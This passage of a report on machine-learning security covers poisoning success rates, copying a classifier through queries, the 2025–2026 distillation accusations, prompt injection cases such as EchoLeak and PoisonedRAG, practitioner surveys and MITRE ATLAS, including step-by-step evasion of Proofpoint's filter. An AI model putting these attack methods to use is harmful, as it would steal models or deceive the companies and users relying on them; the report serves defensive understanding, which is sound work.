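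The poisoned documents must also reach the training data, which Anthropic regards as the attacker's main difficulty. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would get that far. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and simulated the rest without posting anything on live sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt succeeds:

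0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

This is probably too favourable to the attacker. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, whether or not it would accept an automated post. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be as effective as 250 documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison, the type used in the 250-document experiments, although about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

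Graf and colleagues' findings on model size also differ from Hu and colleagues'. They planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, and after clean fine-tuning, larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with less than 15% in one with 709 million. A preference between companies is quite different from a command tied to a trigger, so both results may be right.

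Attackers can also poison image collections that consist of web addresses rather than pictures, by buying addresses whose owners have let them lapse. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of one such collection, LAION-400M, would cost about $60.

### How to copy a model by asking it questions

The simplest models are also the easiest to copy. Suppose the bank's classifier calculates a fraud score from the amount of a payment and whether it takes place at night:

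score = *b* + *w*₁ × amount + *w*₂ × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night-time payment and 0 for any other. The numbers *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the model, and the bank keeps them secret. A thief who can see scores needs only three queries:

| Payment | Score |
|---|---|
| $100, daytime | 7 |
| $200, daytime | 9 |
| $100, night | 19 |

An extra $100 adds 2 points, so *w*₁ is 0.02. Night adds 12 points, so *w*₂ is 12. The first payment scored 7, of which 2 points came from the amount, so *b* is 5. The thief can now work out that a $500 payment at night would score 5 + 10 + 12 = 27 without asking the bank. A model of this type with 50 features has 51 secret numbers, which a thief can recover with 51 well-chosen queries.

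Many classifiers convert the score *s* into a probability *p*, using the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ). This doesn't protect the model, because the thief can recover the score with *s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and continue as before. Stealing the model is harder if the bank rounds its scores or only says whether it has blocked a payment, because each answer then reveals less and the thief needs more of them.

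*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with first setting out the general problem in 2016, when they copied linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries. Siva Kumar and colleagues cited the same paper as their example of model theft in the 2020 table. Later researchers distinguished copies that match the original on normal inputs from copies that also match it on inputs designed to fool it. The first kind is enough for a rival who wants to offer a similar product, but a fraudster practising evasion in private needs a copy that makes the original's mistakes.

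Nobody can solve for the billions of parameters in a large language model this way. *JudgeStealer* (2026) divides attacks on such models into those that copy a model's behavior and those that recover parts of the model itself. Researchers have only partly succeeded at the second kind. In 2024 a team extracted one component, the projection layer, from commercial language models through their public interfaces, according to *DistillGuard* (2026).

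A developer can copy what a language model does by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers and training another model on them. This technique is called distillation, and companies use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The copy may be worse than the original at anything the prompts did not cover, and its quality depends partly on the model the developer chose to train.

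Stealing the weight files, which store a model's parameters, is a different kind of attack. It gives the thief an exact copy to run or alter without sending the owner another query. But the thief must break into a computer or bribe someone with access, and the owner can defend against that with encryption, access controls and other ordinary security. The 2019 list had no obvious entry for respondents who feared losing the files.

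### The distillation accusations of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented cases involve AI companies that accuse competitors of distilling their models. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek attracted attention with a model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals.

The most detailed account came a year later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

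According to Anthropic, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Individual prompts looked harmless, but coordinated accounts sent the same narrow type of request tens of thousands of times, which revealed the campaigns. Anthropic said it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, signs in the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

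Just Security noted that OpenAI had told a congressional committee about similar conduct by DeepSeek employees. Uren (2026) reported in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic described this as the largest known attack of its kind.

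In September the NSA, CISA and FBI officially backed the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Among other measures, they recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that models trained on them would benefit less. This amounts to poisoning the copier's training data, and if the provider suspects the wrong account, a paying customer gets worse answers.

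China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to a Reuters report that ITPro cites. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's claims. Anthropic described the types of evidence it had but did not publish the underlying records. It also used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

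The official account also has a problem with dates. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which cannot have contributed to the original R1, because R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, or may have combined several campaigns into one list.

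People also disagree about whether this is theft. Fortune (2026) presented the February case as a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. It wrote that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post refers to its own terms of service and regional restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have also bought logs of other people's conversations held through legitimate accounts, which is harder to detect or prevent. The article points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could themselves be accused of training on pirated books and scraped articles. It also repeats a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines generated some early training data with a Moonshot model.

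The least certain part is how much the Chinese companies gained. The published figures count exchanges and tokens, not improvements in the resulting models, so they cannot confirm the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how important the practice is to China's AI sector. DeepSeek, the company that American officials discuss first, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February figures. A small number of well-chosen exchanges might still have helped DeepSeek, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

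Even with these doubts, there is better evidence that people attempt model theft than that they attempt poisoning. Anthropic and the US agencies describe traffic from real accounts, whereas the poisoning studies of 2025 and 2026 are experiments by researchers on their own models. In that respect, the six organizations that chose model theft in 2020 look at least as far-sighted as the ten that chose poisoning. But the known targets are companies that sell access to very expensive models, so a retailer with a private pricing algorithm may not face the same danger.

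### Supply-chain attacks and software dependencies

Nobody in the 2020 study chose supply-chain attacks or software dependencies, and both have since led to incidents. In late December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, under the same name as a component of PyTorch. For five days, anyone who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux could receive the fake component, which collected files and settings from their computer. In December 2024, attackers compromised the release process of Ultralytics, a popular image recognition library, and several published versions contained software that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

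Neither attack required knowledge of machine learning. The attackers exploited the type of weakness that the SDL was designed to address, in the ordinary software around the models. Many security analysts in the 2020 study had trusted frameworks such as PyTorch to be safe already.

However, the zero for supply-chain attacks is partly due to an overlap in the list of attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite the same street-sign paper as their example of both a backdoored model and a supply-chain attack. A respondent who feared receiving a tampered model could reasonably have chosen either, and all four who chose one of them chose backdoors. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* treats poisoning, backdoors and supply-chain attacks as stages of one process, in which poisoned data corrupts the training, the backdoor remains in the finished model, and other people download it. An agent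 like those in *SilentCall* could reach its victims this way.

Such overlap doesn't explain why no respondent picked software dependencies. They may have considered these a conventional problem that their security teams already handled, and so picked something that sounded new. Asking about attacks on machine learning encourages that kind of answer.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection received no votes because it was not on the list. The term dates from 2022, and in early 2020 few companies had products in which a language model read other people's documents. The attack works because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents it consults as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish commands from the rest. The nearest entries on the 2019 list were adversarial examples, with two votes, and reprogramming, with none.

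The damage from prompt injection depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction may give a silly answer, but an assistant with access to a company's files may leak them, as researchers showed in 2025 with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the distillation dispute, the US agencies say MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

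It also blurs the definition of poisoning. Many companies now let a language model look up documents before it answers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes an attack, PoisonedRAG, in which adding five malicious documents per question to the collection the model searches produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. This is not poisoning in the sense that the 2020 respondents heard about, because the model was not retrained, but the documents have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues' rare-character trigger combines the two attacks, because the attacker poisons the pretraining text and later has to get the trigger into the agent's input.

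OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, put prompt injection first in the 2025 edition of its top ten for language model applications. Supply-chain weaknesses came third and poisoning fourth. Model theft, which had its own entry in the 2023 edition, became part of a broader entry on uncontrolled use of a model's resources. Because the list covers only language model applications, it can't show that the 2020 respondents were wrong about the systems they had. Poisoned payments still threaten the bank's fraud classifier, but prompt injection doesn't, because the classifier takes numbers as input rather than instructions.

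## Later studies of practitioners and the case that low preparedness was reasonable

Academic researchers soon began to study practitioners too. They mostly surveyed individuals, whereas Microsoft counted organizations, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with the 2020 figures. They generally found the same lack of defences. One group also asked how much of a company's system an outsider can reach, and the answers give some support to the view that many organizations had little reason to prepare.

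### What practitioners knew about the attacks

*I never thought about securing my machine learning systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) measured practitioners' awareness of security and privacy. Appel reports that almost two thirds considered security important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the four attacks the researchers named (inversion, evasion, impersonation and poisoning). The sample size is unclear. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) gives it as 83 people, and *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 72, so the 24% is either 20 people or 17.

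A person can have heard of an attack and know little about it. In 2020, only five of 28 organizations claimed a working knowledge of the subject. Both results can be right if most practitioners had come across a word like "poisoning" without learning to recognize a case of it.

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) used interviews with 15 practitioners to study how they picture these attacks. They worked in fields as different as healthcare, security and human resources, and only about half had a background in security. According to Kakkad and colleagues' summary, the interviewees often did not clearly separate attacks on models from ordinary security problems. At the bank, someone who confuses the two might count the login page as protection against model theft, although a thief can log in as a customer and copy the fraud classifier through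 queries.

Some of the 15 also thought that protecting models was someone else's job. Many of Microsoft's interviewees had similarly said it was the job of cloud providers and the makers of TensorFlow. But Bieringer and colleagues also heard of a few rudimentary attacks that had happened, while Microsoft's study reported none from its interviews.

### Attacks they had seen and attacks they worried about

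Grosse and colleagues followed up those reports with an anonymous questionnaire, which 139 practitioners completed two to three years after Microsoft's interviews. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for users of a toolkit for testing models against attacks, so people interested in the subject are probably overrepresented.

Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said that they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. That is a broad word, and their descriptions varied accordingly:

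- Five described an attack on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning.
- Six described data breaches.
- Four described conventional attacks, such as intruders who used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine wrote nothing, or too little to classify.

Even the five reported cases are doubtful examples of attacks. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third evasion case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to work out the best strategy. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner's employees who labeled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they felt threatened by automation.

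Three of the 139 respondents, or about 2%, described what may have been a deliberate attack on a model. If all nine unclear answers also referred to real attacks, the share would be about 9%. About a quarter of the respondents were academics without industry experience, who had fewer chances to see an attack, so the rate among people in industry could be somewhat higher.

Few respondents expected this to change soon. About half (49.6%) rated the risk of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. Respondents were also asked about their most pressing security challenges before the questionnaire had named any attack. They mentioned concerns about data 52 times, many of them too vague to classify further, ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times, and attacks on machine learning 21 times. The security analyst who told Microsoft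 in 2020 that spearphishing and malware came first was evidently not unusual.

The researchers then described individual attacks and asked respondents how relevant each was to their work. They write that they chose the six that ranked highest in 2020, but the questionnaire omits model inversion and contains only five. It also describes an impossible threat, in which altered training data deletes the model, to check whether respondents were paying attention.

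| Attack, in the order of the questions | Choices in the 2020 study | Average relevance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | 2.37 |
| Evasion | 2 | 1.99 |
| Backdoors | 4 | 1.76 |
| Invented threat | – | 0.26 |
| Membership inference | 3 | 1.71 |
| Model theft | 6 | 1.71 |

The averages are useful only for comparing the attacks, because the researchers also assigned a number to answers that contained no rating.

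Poisoning may be the attack practitioners fear most, but these ratings are weak evidence for it, though Grosse and colleagues present them as confirmation. The ratings of the real attacks never rise from one question to the next, and the researchers acknowledge in an appendix that they could not randomize the order of the questions and that respondents may have got tired. The differences among the other four attacks were not statistically significant, so model theft's fall from second place in 2020 to joint last does not mean much either.

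Respondents who had taken a course on adversarial machine learning rated all five real attacks as more relevant than other respondents did, but had not experienced more circumventions. The course may have made them aware of real dangers, or people who already worried about the attacks may have signed up for it. The survey results do not show which explanation is correct.

The 15 respondents from IT security companies were significantly more concerned about backdoors, evasion and membership inference than the other respondents. Ten of the 28 organizations in Microsoft's 2020 study were in cybersecurity, so its interviewees may have been more worried than people at a typical company. All six organizations in that study that were ready to assign staff were large companies or government bodies. Among the 139 respondents, however, the number of protective measures an organization had in place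 (documentation, security testing, incident response and so on) rose with past incidents, expected risk and experience with machine learning, but not with the number of employees.

### Why so few had defences

Microsoft attributed the lack of defences mainly to organizations' lack of tools and guidance. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, found other obstacles too. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through the freelancing site Upwork for $89 per 90-minute interview. The job offer did not mention security, so the sample is less skewed towards people who cared about it than Microsoft's or the 139-person survey's, though freelancers may not be typical of the profession.

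Nearly half of the 21 practitioners did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Mink and colleagues sort the reasons into three barriers.

Most participants learned only what their projects, compliance training and degree courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. None had encountered the subject in an online course. Three had encountered it at university, but none of these three could describe a specific defence. The other sources were research papers, which many found hard to apply, and podcasts or blogs, which explained attacks better than defences. Only one participant, a data scientist working on defence intelligence, had colleagues who specialized in the security of machine learning.

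They also had little basis for judging their own risk. Only one had tested a model for weaknesses to these attacks before release, and none monitored a running model for signs of them. Some who knew about the attacks misunderstood what an attacker needs. One, whose company offered its models through a public interface, believed that only someone who had broken into its internal systems could create adversarial examples. In fact, an attacker can often create them by querying the interface. Another participant's organization trained models on sensitive financial data and let clients query them. This participant thought the security team would stop any attack first, but a client who extracts training data through queries does not have to get past the security team.

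The third barrier was organizational. The people who collected data, built models and handled security worked separately and often didn't know what the others did. Nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the models, and several participants assumed the job belonged to the security staff, the IT department or the company's owner. Deadlines left little time for protecting models. The defence data scientist estimated that adequate protection required three or four specialists and could cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and a participant who built financial models said a bank would not accept that.

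None of the 21 knew of a ready-made defence they could install, and several hoped that popular libraries such as TensorFlow, or their cloud provider, would supply one. That hope was more realistic than the view of many security analysts Microsoft interviewed in 2020, who assumed the libraries were already safe. Better libraries would reduce the time and expertise needed, but someone would still have to decide that protecting the model was part of their job.

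The most recent of these studies adds little. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, recruiting some with posters at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be about three years older than the paper. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, which does not mean the projects were attacked. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five thought poisoning best described an attack on one.

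Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a background in security worried more about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This fits the earlier survey's finding on training, but the researchers ran six tests on 12 people, and only the result for privacy would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests (0.05 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.008). The paper's text and table appear inconsistent about whether the privacy result concerns education or work experience.

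### The case that little preparation was enough

All these researchers treat missing defences as a problem, but a company can leave a risk alone because dealing with it would cost too much. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) point out that companies apply a defence only if it costs less than the damage from an attack, weighted by the attack's likelihood.

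Suppose the bank puts the chance that someone poisons its fraud classifier at 2% a year, and the likely loss at $5 million:

0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000 a year

Hiring a team of specialists for $1 million a year would waste money even if they stopped every attack. But suppose the bank could stop half of the attacks by spending $20,000 a year to keep payments from newly opened accounts out of the training data. That would prevent an expected $50,000 in losses, so it would be worth doing. A company can therefore be right to forgo expensive measures and still be careless in neglecting cheap ones.

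Many practitioners did have reasons for thinking that the chance of an attack was small. In the 139-person survey, Grosse and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, and sorted the explanations:

| Attack | Most common reasons for considering it irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | Outsiders have no access to the data (14); does not apply to this use (9); doubt that anyone would bother (8) |
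| Evasion | Outsiders have no access to the data (11); does not apply to this use (10); doubt that anyone would bother (7) |
| Membership inference | Does not apply to this use (10); the data are not sensitive (9) |
| Model theft | Does not apply to this use (13); outsiders cannot query the model (7) |

One respondent trained models on their organization's own clinical studies and thought it very unlikely that anyone would interfere with them. Another said their company updated its model continuously, so a stolen copy would soon be worth little. Both gave sensible arguments, whereas Microsoft's 2020 paper mostly describes people who did not know how they could be attacked.

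Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 to find out how often such arguments are correct. The survey asked respondents what third parties could see or change in one of their AI projects. About half of the respondents had models in production.

| Part of the system | Accessible to third parties | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Inputs to the running model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
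| Outputs of the running model | 49.1% | 37.0% |
| The model's parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |

The remaining respondents gave another answer or none. Of the 203 who answered all four questions, about 44% let outsiders both query the model and see its outputs, and about 33% gave them no access at all.

Most attacks require a combination of these, and some combinations were rare. Planting a backdoor through the training data and then using it requires access to both that data and the running model, which was possible in 4.7% of cases. A white-box evasion attack, in which the attacker uses the model's parameters to calculate the best way to fool it, was possible in 4.1%. Attacks that need only queries and answers were feasible much more often, with 34.6% of respondents open to evasion without the parameters, 35.3% to model theft and 37.3% to membership inference.

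Systems that accepted queries from outsiders often limited how many they could send. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit, with relatively few in between. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 40 papers on model theft, most of which described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, which would have been possible on few respondents' systems.

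Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of vulnerable systems may help explain why so few security incidents are known. If they are right, much of the low concern in 2020 may have been justified too, although their survey was done three years later and they do not make that claim about Microsoft's interviewees. They also stress that all the attacks they examined are possible in practice and that companies need defences against them.

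### Attackers who use simpler methods

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) goes further. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses gradients to find the smallest change to an input that fools a model. A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Apruzzese and colleagues, who came from industry and universities, could not identify a single real attacker who worked this way, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

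*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that scans network traffic for intruders. A real intruder does not have the detector's parameters and usually can't query it from outside. Many properties of network traffic are also linked, so an attacker can't change one without affecting others. The paper considers blind alterations, which need no knowledge of the model, the most practical attack, and concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks add a lot of overhead for little benefit in this field.

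Supposed real-world attacks are also often less threatening than they sound. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reviews examples drawn mainly from ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, and lists reasons a case may pose little risk. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to do so.

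These arguments are convincing as a criticism of research priorities but less so as a reason to leave models unprotected, because models still face simple attacks. For example, a thief can vary the amount and time of a card payment until the bank accepts it, without calculating a gradient. A respondent in the 139-person survey described users who tried different comments to find which ones triggered an abuse filter and shared the results. A company with this problem may not need a mathematically robust model, but it would benefit from noticing that the same people keep testing its filter.

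### What the access figures leave out

The 2023 survey supports the case that low preparedness was reasonable much better for some attacks than for others. Poisoning through direct access to the training data looks rare, but model theft does not, because more than a third of respondents met the basic conditions for it. A low limit on queries also protects a simple model less than a complicated one. In the worked example, a thief needed 51 queries to copy a linear model with 50 features, and 27% of respondents used between 10 and 100 features. A limit of 99 queries would not protect respondents whose model was that simple and returned precise scores.

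Attackers can also reach the training data indirectly. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 17% took more than half of it from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned other people's models. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge both routes, but they do not know what quality checks companies apply to public data. In the 2025 experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison language models of very different sizes, so a low percentage of public data is less reassuring, at least for companies that train such models.

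The survey's main figures are about third parties, and its questionnaire grouped a company's clients with its employees. But clients and partners can be attackers. In the clearest poisoning case in the earlier survey, the attackers were a partner's employees, whom the company had asked to label its data. "No third-party access" would also not rule out exposure at the organization whose clients could query models trained on financial data.

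All of this depends on respondents judging their exposure correctly, and some of Mink and colleagues' participants did not. In the earlier survey, five people explained their low concern about evasion by referring to their training data, which an evasion attack doesn't alter. Grosse and colleagues note that their figures cover only the routes practitioners know about, so the real threat may be greater.

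Their results also give little reason to think that companies restricted access in order to protect their models. They tested whether people with more knowledge of security, or of AI security in particular, reported tighter access, and found no significant relationship. A model may be closed to outsiders because the company only needed it internally. That is reasonable, but a company that never considered closed access a safeguard may not notice when a new product opens the model to outsiders.

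Language models have made such a change more likely. A bank might use a language model to summarize payment messages for its fraud staff. It might still say that outsiders cannot query the model because only those staff use it, but every payer can supply text for the model to read. If the model can also look up accounts or send emails, an instruction hidden in a payment message could cause harm even if the attacker never sees an answer. The EchoLeak flaw came from this type of exposure.

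The 2023 survey provides little evidence about such systems. Grosse and colleagues did not recruit people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, and they asked about data and models that the respondent's own team handled. Kakkad and colleagues published in 2026, but their 12 participants, recruited around 2023, cannot provide the missing evidence. To test whether outsiders have more access now, researchers would need to ask the 2023 questions again, this time of people whose products read emails, web pages or customers' documents.

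Greater exposure to attacks in 2026 would not make the decisions of 2020 wrong, because few companies then had products built on language models. But it does weaken the case that low preparedness is reasonable for companies that have since added language models and kept the same precautions. A bank whose only machine learning model is still its fraud classifier is in much the same position as before.

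The low number of known incidents is also hard to interpret, because companies can report only the attacks they notice:

reported rate = actual rate × chance of noticing

A reported rate of 2% could mean that 2% of companies suffered an attack and all of them noticed, or that 20% suffered one and a tenth of them noticed. The second possibility is realistic, because none of the 21 people in Mink and colleagues' study monitored their models for attacks. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated, on a scale of 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. Their answers centred on 50 and spread evenly on both sides, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative.

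The chance of noticing an attack also depends on its type. If a thief gets a stolen card past the bank's classifier, the cardholder will probably complain, and the bank will learn about the loss even if it never learns the method. Nobody complains when a competitor copies a model, so a low count is better evidence that evasion is rare than that model theft is. In the background section of their paper, Mink and colleagues name only three cases with real attackers: Tay, the poisoning of a detection system at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and criminals who fooled the face recognition of the payment company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. They suspect there have been more, which is plausible, but a lack of monitoring is not evidence of hidden attacks.

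The case for low preparedness also assumes that somebody has estimated the risk, even roughly. A company that considered these attacks and decided to spend its money on defending against phishing would have given Microsoft the same answer in 2020 as a company that had never heard of them. Some respondents to the 139-person survey gave explanations that show they had clearly thought about the risk. But most of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed had never assessed it, so even those whose models were in little danger had no way of knowing that.

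## How the finding entered the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and US policy

Assessing the risk to a model requires knowing how people attack models. For ordinary computer networks, security teams can look up attackers' techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Each entry describes a technique, names hacking groups known to use it and suggests ways to detect it. In February 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar catalogue for machine learning, "preferably by extending" ATT&CK. Researchers who published a new attack would register it there, so that a security analyst could look up phishing and poisoning in the same place.

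In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organizations released a catalogue called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. In its announcement, Microsoft cited the interviews as one reason for the project. Five months later, a commission advising the US government also cited the interviews.

### How the matrix is organized

Each column of the matrix is a tactic, meaning a goal an attacker has, and each cell in the column is a technique for achieving it. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) explained that under reconnaissance, for example, an attacker might learn about a model from research papers, code repositories and press releases, or by experimenting with the product that uses it.

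Microsoft's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), a draft from late September, lists techniques that apply only to machine learning, coloured orange, alongside techniques taken directly from ATT&CK, coloured white. The contributors included both because they had analysed real cases and found that some attackers used ordinary hacking, some attacked the model, and some did both.

Microsoft and MITRE copied ATT&CK's layout for the matrix so that security analysts, who already knew ATT&CK, would not have to learn a new system. Siva Kumar and colleagues had preferred an extension of ATT&CK, but the matrix was a separate table, described in the draft as "not yet part of" ATT&CK.

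Case studies accompany the table and show how the techniques fit together in practice. The draft contains six, plus an empty entry for one that MITRE had still to write:

- An outside researcher got into the source code of Clearview AI, a face recognition company. A configuration error let anyone register as a new user, and the code contained keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples.
- Two researchers rebuilt GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, from public documentation before OpenAI had released the full version.
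- Researchers got malicious emails past a filter made by the security company Proofpoint.
- Twitter users poisoned Tay, Microsoft's chatbot.
- Microsoft's own red team disrupted an internal service. It used a valid account to find the model file and training data, worked out adversarial examples offline, then sent them to the live service.
- A team at Bosch fed false sensor readings to one of the company's own devices to copy the model inside it, then used the copy to fool the device.

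Microsoft described the matrix as "grounded in real attacks", which is true only in a broad sense. Tay is the only one of the six cases in which the attackers meant harm. Microsoft and Bosch attacked their own systems, and researchers carried out the other three attacks. The Clearview case involved no technique specific to machine learning, but the contributors sensibly included it to remind readers that protecting a model starts with ordinary security.

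According to the draft itself, the matrix listed only known attacks, recommended no definitive defences and gave no way to rank the risks. An analyst at the bank could use it to learn that someone might poison the fraud classifier, but not to decide whether preventing this was worth $20,000 a year.

### The Proofpoint case, step by step

Proofpoint's filter used machine learning to score incoming emails. Two researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, found a way to get malicious ones past it. The third column below gives the tactic that best fits each step under the definitions in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the current version of the catalogue.

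| Step | What the researchers did | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collected the scores that the filter wrote into email headers, the technical lines above a message | AI Model Access |
| 2 | Trained a copy of the filter on those scores | AI Attack Staging |
| 3 | Used an algorithm to find emails that fooled the copy | AI Attack Staging |
| 4 | Used what they had learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably | Defense Evasion |

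The researchers did not have to break into Proofpoint's systems, because anyone who could read the headers had indirect access to the model through a product that used it. MITRE counts such access as a form of model access.

Breaking the attack into steps helps a defender see where to intervene. Steps 2 and 3 happen on the attacker's own computer, where Proofpoint can't see them, and MITRE notes that such offline work is hard to prevent. That leaves the beginning and end of the attack. At the beginning, a company could round its scores or keep them out of email headers, and the draft mentions limiting the number of digits in a score as advice for a later edition. At the end, the company could look for emails that resemble known malicious ones but score unusually well.

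The case also affects how to read the 2020 ranking of attacks. Microsoft reported in its announcement that model theft was usually a step towards evasion. A respondent worried about a fraudster who copies a classifier to evade it could therefore have chosen either theft, which was chosen six times, or evasion, which was chosen twice.

### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

In 2021, MITRE turned the matrix into ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). HiddenLayer, which sells security for machine learning, dates the first release to June. In a university guide to the subject, Law describes ATLAS as version 2.0 of the matrix under a new name, with more organizations taking part.

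It has grown a lot since then. In the table below, the first row comes from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes, the second from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the third from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide that cites MITRE's change log.

| Edition | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
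| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

The numbers of techniques and case studies both grew by a factor of 2.8 in about four years. This growth doesn't measure the change in how often machine learning is attacked, because the technique count also rises when MITRE adds a method that researchers have only tried in a laboratory or splits one technique into several. Part of the recent growth comes from AI agents, which hardly existed as products in 2021. In September 2025, MITRE added techniques for attacking them with the help of Zenity, a security company.

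*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the most recent phase of the project, which ended in April 2026. In that phase, MITRE and its partners added or developed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The table's last row probably includes some of these already. MITRE also began publishing monthly updates and produced its first "rapid response" report, which analyses a new incident soon after it happens. Five of the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank are banks, and Microsoft is still a contributor.

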